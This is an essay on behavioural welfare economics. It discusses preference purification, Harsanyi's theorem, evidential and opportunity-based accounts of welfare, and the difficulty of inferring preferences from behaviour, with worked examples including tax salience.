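*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) offers purifiers a definition that makes no claim about hidden mental processes. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person formed them. For example, if you intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires you to choose fruit, and believe that the choice is up to you, then you should intend to choose fruit. You could meet this requirement by reasoning, by luck, or because a friend pointed out the mismatch.

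Beck then imagines a version of the person who meets all such requirements but whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to the person's actual ones. The purified preferences are the ones this version would have. Beck compares finding them to cleaning up a room, whereas Infante and colleagues describe something more like peeling an onion to reach what is inside.

There may be more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent. Someone who eats cake but intends to stay healthy could become consistent by choosing fruit or by giving up that intention. Beck accepts that both consistent versions may be equally close to the actual person, and proposes choosing between them using widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is generally good for people. Beck treats preferences as evidence of welfare, so other evidence, including these beliefs, can count as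 well.

The tiebreaker is less useful in Savage's case, because he could have made his choices consistent with a single change, by switching to either Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. Infante and colleagues note that he decided between these by considering a further choice, between the gift and ten chances in eleven of the larger prize, where he felt surer of his inclination. They see nothing wrong with that, but someone else might feel surest about Gamble 4 and switch to Gamble 2 instead. We have no shared belief about welfare that would settle which of them is right.

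Beck's definition also gives little support for correcting Ruth's answer. A single judgement about one gamble can't be inconsistent with itself, and a utility of 0.90 fits hers exactly. Unless her other answers conflict with it, the closest consistent version of Ruth would give the same answer. Beck suggests, as an illustration, that an economist might look for the expected utility model that best fits a person's choices. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead fit prospect theory and then remove part of it, which can change the advice even when the choices were already consistent.

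Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, agrees that we can require preferences to be informed and consistent without supposing that an inner agent produced them. The paper adds that consistent preferences tend to serve people better, since people with circular preferences are vulnerable to a sure loss, like the traveller who paid to exchange tickets until they held their original ticket again. This is a reason to avoid some patterns of choice, but it doesn't show that people have a complete ranking of their options. For example, Infante and colleagues describe someone who never exchanges anything, whatever they start with. This person can't lose money through a series of trades, yet no single ranking of the options explains what they keep.

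### Two principles that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the difficulty as an impossibility result about four axioms. They give formal versions in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023). Write x C_γ y if a person chooses x over y in frame γ, and x ≻_γ y if x is better than y for that person in frame γ. The axioms are:

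1. Normative individualism: x is better than y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one frame, and x must be better if the person chooses it over y in every frame.
2. Choice context-independence: the person makes the same choices in every frame, so C_γ = C_γ′ for all γ and γ′.
3. Normative context-independence: what is better for the person is the same in every frame, so ≻_γ = ≻_γ′ for all γ and γ′.
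4. Consumer sovereignty: in each frame, what the person chooses is what is better for them, so ≻_γ = C_γ.

If the first two axioms hold, so do the other two. In that case, a person who chooses fruit over cake in one frame chooses it in every frame, and by normative individualism fruit is better in every frame. Traditional welfare economics could therefore accept all four axioms without having to decide which mattered most.

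Because Joe violates the second axiom, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence can't both hold. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is at the front and that fruit is better when fruit is at the front, but normative context-independence requires the same one to be better in both cases. Normative individualism doesn't determine which one that is, because Joe chooses each of them in some frame.

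Economists who purify preferences keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think this is hard to justify when choices depend on the frame, because preferences might still vary after the errors were removed. They conclude only that a general method for inferring true preferences "might be impossible". The proof establishes less than the word "impossibility" suggests, since it shows that the two principles conflict for people like Joe but leaves open whether Joe has a stable preference. It does mean that an economist who says what is best for Joe has relied on something besides Joe's choices.

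Correcting Ruth's answer may also violate normative individualism. Suppose she would refuse the operation with an 80 per cent chance of success however we phrased the question. Normative individualism then implies that refusing is better for her, while the corrected utilities imply that having the operation is. In a later paper, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) warn that economists who define welfare in advance may violate this axiom, which they consider arguably the most desirable value to keep. They propose replacing consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, "consumer autonomy", which allows that people can make errors. They also want economists to state openly which values they rely on.

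What we count as an error matters for Ruth's treatment. One doctor may think she made a mistake only if she misunderstood the odds, and so leave her answer at 0.90. Another may think any departure from expected utility theory is a mistake, and so change it to 0.71. The two doctors could agree about everything Ruth said and understood, and still disagree about whether to operate.

### Whether the corrected numbers measure well-being

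Suppose Ruth recovers enough to think it over. Like Savage, she accepts expected utility theory, and after reflection she settles on 0.71. Her preferences then need no further purification, but that leaves open whether 0.71 measures how well her life with the illness goes.

Harsanyi, who wanted to use such numbers in ethics, published a theorem in 1955 that seemed to support utilitarianism. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that a social planner's preferences do too. He also assumed that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

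W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of person i, and aᵢ is the weight the planner gives it. The planner seems to be a utilitarian, although Harsanyi assumed only rational preferences and respect for unanimous indifference.

Sen objected that the theorem concerns numbers that represent preferences, and that a sum of these need not be a sum of well-being. The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Ruth's case illustrates it. Suppose her well-being is 0.5 with the illness and would be 1 in full health, and she ranks gambles by the average square root of her well-being because she is averse to risking it. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so she would make the choices that a utility of 0.71 predicts. Curing her would add 0.29 to her utility but 0.5 to her well-being.

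If everyone were like this, and the weights were equal, Harsanyi's planner would add up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 0 to 0.25 would count for as much as raising someone else from 0.25 to 1, since each adds 0.5 to the sum. A utilitarian would consider the second gain three times as large. The planner's ranking therefore isn't utilitarian, though it may be good, and some people will prefer it because it favours the worse off.

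Harsanyi could reply that if Ruth would accept a serious risk of death to be rid of her illness, that is surely some evidence of how bad the illness is. But he could measure her well-being this way only if he also assumed that a rational person is neutral towards risks to well-being itself, which the axioms don't require.

A doctor who only wants to do what Ruth would prefer on reflection can ignore this dispute, because both accounts of her utilities fit the same preferences. But the health service has to compare her cure with treatments for other people, and she may have a much stronger claim on its budget if the cure is worth 0.5 to her than if it is worth 0.29.

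## Choices as fallible evidence, and opportunity as an alternative to welfare

However carefully a doctor purifies Ruth's preferences, they don't settle how much a cure would add to her well-being. Hausman and McPherson accept that people's preferences can differ from what is good for them, because of self-sacrifice or false beliefs. But they think economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor uses a high temperature, which in the right circumstances is good evidence of an infection though it isn't itself an infection.

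Hausman (2012) adds in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. An adviser who accepts this needs a way to tell when preferences are good evidence.

### When a choice is good evidence

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, breaks Hausman's view down into three conditions:

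1. The person has true beliefs about the available options.
2. The person is a competent judge of what serves their well-being.
3. The person is choosing with the aim of promoting their own well-being.

Hersch imagines someone with a drink that contains arsenic. A person who meets all three conditions won't drink it. Someone who doesn't know what arsenic is may drink it. Someone else may know what it will do and drink it anyway, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisonous. Neither choice is evidence that the drink is good for the person.

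Suppose Lena buys the bread she has bought for years, and in the same week has to divide her pension savings among a dozen funds.

| Condition | The usual loaf | The pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | She has eaten most of the loaves on the shelf and can see the prices. | She hasn't read the list of fees and doesn't know what half the funds invest in. |
| Competent judgement | She learns by dinner whether she likes a loaf, though not what it does to her heart. | She would have to judge what she will need at 80, and will find out too late to choose again. |
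| Aims at her own good | Yes, unless she is buying for a guest or boycotting a baker. | Mostly, though she may accept a lower income to provide for her partner. |

None of the conditions requires Lena to maximise a utility function. She probably buys the bread out of habit, so a model in which she compares every loaf misdescribes her. But she formed the habit by trying loaves and keeping to the one she liked, so her purchase is still good evidence about her welfare. A model of her pension choice might predict perfectly that she will take the first fund on the list, but her choice would still be weak evidence about her welfare.

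The evidence can also be good for one part of a choice and poor for the rest. If Lena sees two versions of the same fund side by side, with the fees in large print, her choice of the cheaper one is about as trustworthy as her choice of bread.

How much a choice should count as evidence of welfare depends on how often people in that position choose well. Suppose an adviser is comparing two funds, X and Y, and other evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that X is better for Lena. She picks Y. If savers like her pick the better of two funds 55 times in 100, her choice should lower the adviser's confidence in X only to about 77 per cent. If they pick the better one 90 times in 100, the adviser's confidence should fall to about 31 per cent. Sarch argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence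 we have.

### Checking the conditions without a theory of welfare

We would have to know which fund is better for savers before we could learn how often they pick it. The evidential account therefore seems to need a theory of welfare, which Hausman and McPherson hoped to do without.

Hausman concedes, in a passage that Hersch quotes, that an economist needs "some notion of what is good for people", but he denies that this notion has to be a philosophical theory. Platitudes are enough, for example that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. People who disagree about what welfare ultimately consists in can accept these.

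But if platitudes told us what is good for people, we wouldn't need to look at their choices. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, in which we use platitudes to test people's choices in easy cases and, if they choose well, trust their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers. Everyone agrees that it is worse to pay more for a stale loaf. Shoppers avoid doing this, so we have reason to trust their choices between rye and wheat. Everyone also agrees that it is worse to pay a higher fee for an identical fund, so if many of Lena's colleagues do, an adviser has reason to distrust their choices between funds that differ in risk.

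Hersch's own objection is that the same argument supports other measures of welfare. Platitudes suggest that people can often judge how well their lives are going, so economists could use surveys of life satisfaction. Economists can also use platitudes to identify misleading survey answers. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole, but nobody thinks a dime improves a life that much. Choices are also misleading evidence of welfare in some cases, and where platitudes support both measures, Hausman's account gives no reason to prefer choices.

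This matters when the measures disagree. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that income and happiness are much more weakly correlated across countries and over time than among people within one country. Other economists dispute the finding. If it is correct, a government that judges welfare by income will value economic growth far more than one that judges it by life satisfaction. Hersch concludes that policy-makers must either commit to a theory of welfare, choose a measure on practical grounds such as convenience, or stop trying to promote welfare.

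Hersch's other example seems less damaging. It concerns colonoscopy patients whose preferences conflict with a measure that adds up the pain of every moment. Hausman could reply that patients who choose a longer procedure because they misremember how much it hurt have a false belief about their options, so their choices fail the first condition. We don't need a theory of welfare to see that their choices fail it.

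Growth is a harder case, because someone who works for a higher income might not be making any such mistake. An economist could settle the case by adopting a theory of welfare, such as the informed preference theory that Fumagalli defends, but would have to give up Hausman's neutrality between theories.

### Preferences too vague for a precise measure

Even a well-informed and competent person may have no precise preferences for an economist to discover. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) discusses people whose attitudes are "fuzzy", meaning vague or indeterminate. Welfare here means what Thoma calls subjective interest, which is what people want or judge desirable for themselves.

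In Thoma's example, someone is choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

A flat-hunter who compares flats by counting advantages will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E, which is a circle. Expected utility theory requires a consistent ranking, but several are possible. If we score each feature from 1 for the worst to 3 for the best, every flat gets 6 points. Giving a little extra weight to size puts E first and C last, giving it to the commute puts D first and E last, and giving it to nature puts C first and D last. If the flat-hunter has no settled view about how much space they would give up to be closer to nature, their attitudes don't determine which of these rankings to use.

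Calling the flat-hunter indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Someone exactly indifferent between C and D would prefer D if it were one square metre larger, but a person who can't weigh space against nature may still be unable to choose.

Vague desires cause a similar problem, because they can produce preferences that no utility function fits. Between a tacky flat and a tasteful one there could be a hundred others, each differing from the next by a door handle. Someone looking for a flat might be indifferent between any two adjacent flats in this series and still clearly prefer the tasteful flat to the tacky one.

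Thoma grants that a precise model may be a reasonable idealisation for describing choices, and even that people ought to make their preferences precise. The fallacy is to conclude from this that economists can measure welfare precisely before people have made their preferences precise. An economist who reasons this way may correct people who have made no mistake, such as someone who keeps changing their mind between two flats but loses nothing by it. The economist's own values may also decide the result. Thoma thinks this happens when advisers assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, or when they use prospect theory to correct answers like Ruth's, a correction that favours neutrality towards risk.

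Economists can avoid the fallacy by accepting that some options have no ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Or they can use other values to rank these options, provided they say so openly and the choice of values is under democratic control.

Precise models may still be useful to an economist who accepts gaps in a ranking. Suppose flat F is as small as C and as close to nature, but has a short commute. F is better than C whatever weights we give the three features, as long as the commute counts for something. An economist could rank the flats under many sets of weights and report only the rankings that never change. F and D would remain unranked, because D is larger and F is closer to nature. Each of these models would misdescribe the flat-hunter by assuming exact weights, but the conclusion that F is better than C doesn't depend on any of them being right.

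Hausman could accept all this and still think there is more to find out about the person's welfare. If welfare consists in pleasure, for example, one of the flats might make the person happier even though their preferences don't favour it. Thoma's argument limits what we can learn about subjective interest, but there may be other evidence about how well a person's life will go.

### When a policy changes the preferences

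A policy can also change the preferences that an adviser would use to judge it. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) find that climate economists commonly ignore this, although influences on people's travel preferences can last after those people relocate. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues write in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* that efforts to reduce smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed.

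VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* gives the example of policies to reduce meat consumption, which could lower welfare if people have a strong and unchanging taste for meat. Suppose Omar's utility is 10 for a dinner with meat and 6 for one with beans. A tax makes him switch to beans, and after five years his utilities are 7 for meat and 9 for beans. The switch lowers his utility by 4 per dinner under his old preferences and raises it by 2 under his new ones. A model that allowed for his changing tastes could predict every dinner without showing which preferences to use in judging his welfare.

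The 10 for his old dinners and the 9 for his new ones come from separate scales, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. Comparing them to conclude that he is slightly worse off is meaningless unless something other than his choices connects the two scales.

After five years, Omar knows how to cook beans and has lived with both diets, so he may be a better judge than he was before the tax. But people sometimes learn to be content with what they can't change, as in Sen's example of a destitute beggar who is satisfied with life. On the evidential account, Omar's health and what he says about his dinners could help us decide which has happened. The answer also affects the size of the tax. If a policy changes people's tastes, it can change what it costs them to cut emissions. Mattauch and Hepburn argue that this can change the best rate for a carbon tax.

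### Judging policies by what people are able to choose

An economist could also ask what Omar is free to eat, without choosing between his old and new preferences. Sugden, who co-wrote the critique of preference purification, defends this approach in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He puts opportunity before welfare, and thinks people can have an interest in opportunities even if their preferences are incoherent.

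His opportunity criterion compares the sets of options open to a person. One set is better than another if it contains everything in the other and something else that the person might want. Suppose a cafeteria offers Joe cake and fruit:

- If it adds soup and changes nothing else, Joe has more opportunity, whatever he ends up eating.
- If it stops selling cake, he has less.
- If it moves the fruit to the front of the counter, his options are the same, so his opportunity is too.
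- If it replaces the cake with soup, neither set contains the other, and the criterion doesn't rank them.

Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens, who each need a reason to agree to a policy, rather than to a planner who wants to improve their lives. He describes a responsible person as someone who identifies with their own past, present and future actions, whether or not those actions fit a single set of preferences. Joe can therefore want cake available on days he feels like cake, and fruit on other days, without deciding which he truly prefers.

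This criterion needs no utility function, so a false one can't distort it. It does need predictions, because the options open to one person depend on what others choose. If the new soup is so popular that the cafeteria stops baking cakes, Joe has gained one option but lost another. An inaccurate model of the other customers could lead an adviser to promise Joe more options than he will get.

### Fumagalli's objections

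Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, argues that opportunities are no better a foundation for welfare economics than preferences. One objection is that most policies add some options and remove others, so the opportunity criterion often can't rank them. Counting options doesn't solve this, because a shop with twenty similar jams doesn't offer more opportunity than a shop with ten different foods. To judge how different two options are, we probably have to know what people care about, but Sugden wants to define opportunity without referring to preferences. Sugden accepts that we may not be able to measure opportunity. Fumagalli replies that governments often have to compare policies anyway.

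Fumagalli also doubts that more opportunity is always better for people. Lena might ask for a savings plan that she can't draw on until she is 60, because she knows she would otherwise spend the money. In Sugden's theory, an opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities has "zero value". Sugden thinks people have good reason to restrict themselves only in exceptional cases, while Fumagalli thinks such cases are common. If Lena still wants the plan after thinking it over, it is hard to see why keeping the right to withdraw would serve her interests.

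Extra options can also make everyone worse off. Suppose two people fish in the same lake, and each earns 3 when both use rods. If the law also allows nets and only one person uses a net, that person earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both use nets, each earns 1. Each earns more with a net whatever the other does, so both use nets and earn 1 instead of 3.

Sugden could reply that neither person's set of options has simply grown, because neither can still earn 3 once the other uses a net. I think this reply would succeed, but it means that an adviser has to predict how people will use a new freedom before saying it gives them more opportunity.

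Sugden's criterion also faces an objection about distribution, because it starts from what people already own. In the earlier example where Ada has nine tenths of the bread and wine, giving some of it to Ben would expand his options but shrink hers, so the criterion can't support it. Fumagalli points out that if past injustice produced the present holdings, this starting point will tend to preserve its effects. Ben might also reject the arrangement, which is awkward for Sugden, who aims to justify his recommendations to each person separately.

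Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences is qualified. It relies partly on the claim that people's choices are rarely too inconsistent for economists to reconstruct such preferences, especially if they also use other evidence. That may be right about people whose preferences are stable but hard to observe, but it doesn't help with Thoma's flat-hunter, who has no precise preferences to reconstruct.

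### An anti-paternalist alternative

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) argues that Sugden gives up on ranking outcomes too soon. Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's case against purified preferences, and adds that if these preferences are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may reveal little about people's present interests. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't show that reading is not in the interests of the rest of us.

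Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about the features of their options, such as taste, price and healthiness. People form preferences by weighing these desires against each other, and they can make mistakes when they do. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might turn down a mince pie because she wrongly believes that it contains meat. An adviser with clear evidence of the error can disregard her choice, but should otherwise defer to it, as in Bernheim's test for mistakes.

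Thoma combines this with Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and uses people's desires to explain why the criterion should track their interests. If a customer never takes liquorice when another snack is available, wherever the cafeteria puts it, her desires probably favour the other snacks on any reasonable weighting, as with flats F and C. If she takes chocolate or a banana depending on which is at eye level, either her desires don't determine which is better for her or we lack the evidence to tell. We can draw both conclusions without assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

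Consistent choices may still rest on a false belief. The customer might avoid liquorice everywhere because she has always wrongly believed that it contains gelatine. An adviser therefore has to check her beliefs as well as her choices, much as Hausman's first condition requires.

Thoma's approach can rank some changes that Sugden's can't. If the cafeteria replaces the liquorice with nuts, Thoma can say that the customer now has a better snack available, but Sugden can't compare the two sets of options. Thoma admits, though, that correcting people's mistakes about how to reach their goals is still paternalism, if a milder kind. If we defer to people's goals out of respect, even when those goals are bad for them, it isn't clear why we shouldn't also respect the vegetarian's refusal of the pie.

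### Advice from a wrong model

Suppose an employer wants to close six of its twelve pension funds. An economist has a model in which employees compare the expected utility of all twelve. The model has predicted each fund's share of savings well, but interviews show that most employees look only at the first few funds on the list. The model implies that closing the six funds would cost the average employee the equivalent of $40 a year.

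An adviser who follows Hausman wouldn't report the $40 as a loss of welfare, because employees who haven't looked at most of the funds don't meet his conditions. The adviser could still use the model to forecast where the savings would go, if its forecasts are reliable for the shorter list, and then compare the fees. If the employer were closing a bakery, the adviser might accept a welfare estimate from an equally fictional model, because people are familiar with the bread they buy.

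An adviser who follows Thoma would want to know what employees choose when the funds appear in a different order. If employees understand a fund and avoid it wherever it appears, the adviser can say that the remaining alternatives are better for them. If their choices change with the order and nobody has clearly made a mistake, the adviser would leave those funds unranked rather than use the model to rank them.

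Sugden's criterion makes the $40 irrelevant. Closing the funds reduces employees' opportunity, even if few of them would have chosen those funds. If the closures also allow lower fees on the other six funds, neither menu contains the other, and the criterion does not rank them. The adviser could then tell employees which funds they would lose and how much they would save in fees, and ask whether they agree to the change.

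## Why models with equal predictions can disagree about welfare

The model predicted savings well, so without the interviews the employer's economist would have had no reason to doubt the $40 estimate. But even perfect predictions can fail to determine such an estimate.

Suppose Maya always buys whichever cereal is at eye level. For years that has been muesli, but the shop is about to move the muesli to the bottom shelf and put cornflakes in its place. In one model, Maya prefers the eye-level cereal because she hates bending and hardly cares what she eats. In another, she notices only the eye-level shelf but would much rather eat muesli. Both models predict that she will buy cornflakes after the move. The move does her hardly any harm if the first model is right, but she loses a breakfast she enjoys if the second is right.

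The manager could try other prices and shelf positions. If Maya ignores a $2 discount on the muesli, perhaps she didn't see it, or perhaps she would pay more than $2 to avoid bending. If both cereals are at eye level and she takes the muesli, we learn that she prefers it, but not by how much. Economists say that a kind of data identifies a quantity if an unlimited amount of it would fit only one value of that quantity. Each trial rules out some explanations of Maya's behaviour, but it isn't obvious that even unlimited trials would identify how much worse off the move makes her.

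### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no number of trials would be enough without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation and stands for what the person is after, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and inattention. The result is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. An observer who knows the policy looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy

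p(R) = π

Let R give Maya 1 for taking the eye-level packet and 0 for anything else. At least three pairs then produce her purchases:

- A maximiser of R takes the action with the highest score.
- A minimiser of −R takes the action with the lowest score. Taking the eye-level packet scores −1 and everything else scores 0, so this person always does what they like least.
- A creature of habit scores every action 0 and takes the eye-level packet regardless.

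Helping Maya buy the eye-level packet is good for her if she is the maximiser, bad for her if she is the minimiser, and makes no difference if she is the creature of habit.

A planner that ignores goals and reaches for the eye-level packet will produce Maya's purchases whatever goal R we attribute to her. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help identify the goal.

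This is worse than the ambiguity about scale in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Squaring the traveller's utilities changed the gaps between cities, but Cardiff still ranked first. Here the ranking itself can be reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result showing that if an adviser knows nothing about R, then for any policy the adviser follows, there is some reward function on which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

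### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Nobody thinks Maya is a minimiser. One might hope to exclude such stories because they are needlessly complicated, as scientists do when they prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

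1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines are enough to produce the maximiser, the minimiser or the creature of habit. For the creature of habit, the extra lines just tell the planner to ignore the reward and run the policy.
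3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

They also show that negating both the planner and the reward function gives an opposite pair that is about as complex and produces the same behaviour. A correct account of what Maya wants is therefore about as simple as its exact reverse.

They argue that a realistic pair would probably be more complex than these, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include details like this. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about, as they do over Allais's puzzle.

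This last claim is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. One could invent a language in which the realistic pair is a single character long. But the negative conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the realistic pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would still only produce a tie. Counting every character wouldn't usefully break the tie, because "take the lowest" is no longer than "take the highest", and any small difference would reflect the programming language rather than Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, since the creature of habit runs about as fast as the policy.

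### Modest assumptions about people

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They argue that simplicity is not enough to replace such assumptions, which have to come from somewhere other than behaviour, but they hope that a few of them would let us infer the rest from enough data.

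We can easily accept that people want something, and that when they know their options they get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random. These assumptions exclude the creature of habit and the minimiser. They don't exclude the Maya who hates bending, because she gets what she wants, or the Maya who sees only one shelf, because she doesn't know her options. To decide between those two, we need to know what Maya notices in that shop, which we can't work out from general truths about people.

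Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The label fits some assumptions better than others. Whether Maya saw the bottom shelf is a matter of fact, even if we can't tell from her purchases. It is closer to a value judgement to say that a shop should count her dislike of bending as part of her welfare.

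### A tax that shoppers forget

Economists can sometimes change what people notice without changing what they can buy. In most American shops, the price on the shelf leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. *Salience and Taxation* (2009) tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in 2006, Chetty, Looney and Kroft attached extra tags to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. The tags showed the price including the 7.375 per cent tax.

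If shoppers had already been counting the tax, the tags would have told them nothing new. In fact, weekly sales fell by 2.2 units per product category from a base of 29, or 7.6 per cent, relative to untagged toiletries in the same store and to toiletries in two similar stores. Chetty and colleagues estimated that a price rise of 1 per cent reduces sales of these products by 1.59 per cent. Shoppers who had been ignoring the tax completely should therefore have bought about 11.7 per cent less when they saw it. The share of the tax that they had been taking into account, θ, is then

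θ = 1 − 7.6/(1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35

They also compared two taxes on beer, using data from American states between 1970 and 2003. The posted price includes the excise tax but not the sales tax. After adjusting for the other goods that sales tax covers, they found that people responded to the sales tax about 6 per cent as strongly as to the excise tax.

The supermarket estimate of 0.35 is less certain than it looks because it depends on the figure of 1.59, which comes from ordinary changes in shop prices. *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) reports an experiment in which a grocery chain set random prices for 409 products at 82 stores. A price rise of 1 per cent reduced sales by only 0.34 per cent on average, whereas ordinary price changes at the chain's other stores suggested a fall of about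 2 per cent. If the true figure for the Californian toiletries were also 0.34, showing the tax should have reduced sales by at most 2.5 per cent, so most of the fall would need another explanation. Perhaps the tags themselves put shoppers off. Chetty and colleagues accept this possibility, which is one reason they also studied beer. The products and stores in the two studies were different, so we can't substitute 0.34 for 1.59.

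### One set of sales, two welfare losses

Inattention can change an estimate of welfare even if it makes no difference to the predicted sales. Suppose a product costs $20 to make and sells at a posted price of $20. Demand is

x = 100 − 2(p + 0.5t)

where p is the posted price and t is a tax that the cashier adds. Buyers respond to half the tax, so a tax of $10 reduces sales from 60 to 50. Assume that the producer keeps the price at $20, and ignore the effect of the tax on what buyers can afford. An economist who believes that buyers pay full attention could fit the same sales with the demand function x = 80 − (p + t).

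| | Full attention | Half attention |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 80 − (p + t) | 100 − 2(p + 0.5t) |
| Sales at $20, no tax | 60 | 60 |
| Sales at $20, tax of $10 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the lost units to buyers | $20 to $30 each | $20 to $25 each |
| Welfare loss | $50 | $25 |
| Sales at $30, no tax | 50 | 40 |

The government gains the tax that buyers pay, so the overall loss comes only from the ten units that people no longer buy. With full attention, those units were worth $25 each on average and cost $20 to make, so the loss is 10 × $5 = $50. With half attention, buyers acted as if the price had risen to only $25, so the units they gave up were worth $22.50 each on average and the loss is 10 × $2.50 = $25. Chetty and colleagues' formula multiplies half of θ by the square of the tax and by the fall in sales per dollar of tax, which also gives ½ × 0.5 × 100 × 1 = $25.

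At a posted price of $20, both models predict sales of 60 − t for every tax, so more data on taxes would not distinguish them. The last row shows that data on posted prices would, which is why Chetty and colleagues recommend measuring the response to prices as well as to taxes.

Even then, the figure of $25 depends on Chetty and colleagues' explicit assumptions that a tax affects people's welfare only through what they end up buying, and that people choose correctly when they can see the full price. Suppose instead that buyers know about the tax and approve of it, so that paying a dollar of tax feels like losing 50 cents. They would buy the same amounts at every price and tax, but they wouldn't be making a mistake. If we count their satisfaction as part of their welfare, the tax costs buyers $275 and raises $500, a net gain of $225 instead of a loss of $25.

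The supermarket tags count against this story, because a reminder shouldn't affect people who already take the tax into account. Two surveys also count against it. When Chetty and colleagues asked 91 customers which of eight products were taxable, the median customer got seven right. But when they showed a class of students a photograph of the ordinary tags and asked for the total bill, only 18 per cent came within 25 cents of the correct amount. With the new tags, 75 per cent did. People seem to know about the tax but forget to include it, which is a good reason to trust the choices they make when they can see the tax.

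We also set aside the effect of the tax on what buyers can afford. This effect can matter a great deal for expensive goods. Someone who doesn't notice the tax and buys the same car as before may have to spend less on food than they would have liked, so a tax can reduce welfare even if it doesn't change car sales.

### When attention differs between people

The $25 figure also depends on the assumption that all buyers overlook the same share of the tax. Suppose instead that half of them ignore the tax and the other half count all of it, and that each group's demand is 50 minus the price it perceives. At $20 with no tax, each group buys 30 units. With the tax, the inattentive group still buys 30 and the attentive group buys 20. Total sales fall from 60 to 50 as before, and they also match the half-attention model at any other price and tax at which both groups keep buying.

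But now all ten lost units would have gone to attentive buyers, who valued them between $20 and $30, so the loss is $50. An attentive person who values the product at $29 goes without it, while an inattentive person who values it at $21 buys it for $30. According to *Attending to inattention*, total demand gives only a lower bound on the welfare loss when attention varies between people. So data on both prices and taxes can't distinguish a population of half-attentive buyers from a mixture of attentive and inattentive ones, even though they distinguished the two models in the table.

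Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, tried to measure how much differences in people's attention to a sales tax matter for welfare. They offered household products to 2,998 Americans online, with no sales tax, the usual local tax or three times that tax. On average, people responded to the usual tax as if it were a quarter of its size, and to the triple tax as if it were just under half its size. The researchers estimated how much people differed by combining data on participants' purchases with a survey question in which participants classified themselves. They found that these differences more than tripled the estimated welfare loss from taxes of the usual size.

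### How much a model of inattention reveals

Theorists have also built inattention into models of individual choice. In a two-stage model, a person first narrows the menu to a shortlist, perhaps of the options they notice, and then chooses their favorite from it. In the limited-attention version, removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice.

Suppose Maya takes muesli when the shop has muesli, granola and cornflakes, but takes granola when the cornflakes have sold out. She must have noticed the cornflakes the first time, since otherwise their absence would have made no difference. She took muesli instead, so she prefers muesli to cornflakes. We still can't tell how she ranks muesli and granola, because she may not have noticed the muesli when she took granola.

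If her choices had been perfectly consistent, we would have learned nothing about her preferences, because a model in which she notices only the packet she buys would fit those choices whatever she preferred. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, call this "rather paradoxical", because economists designed the models to generalise rational choice but can learn preferences from them only when people choose irrationally.

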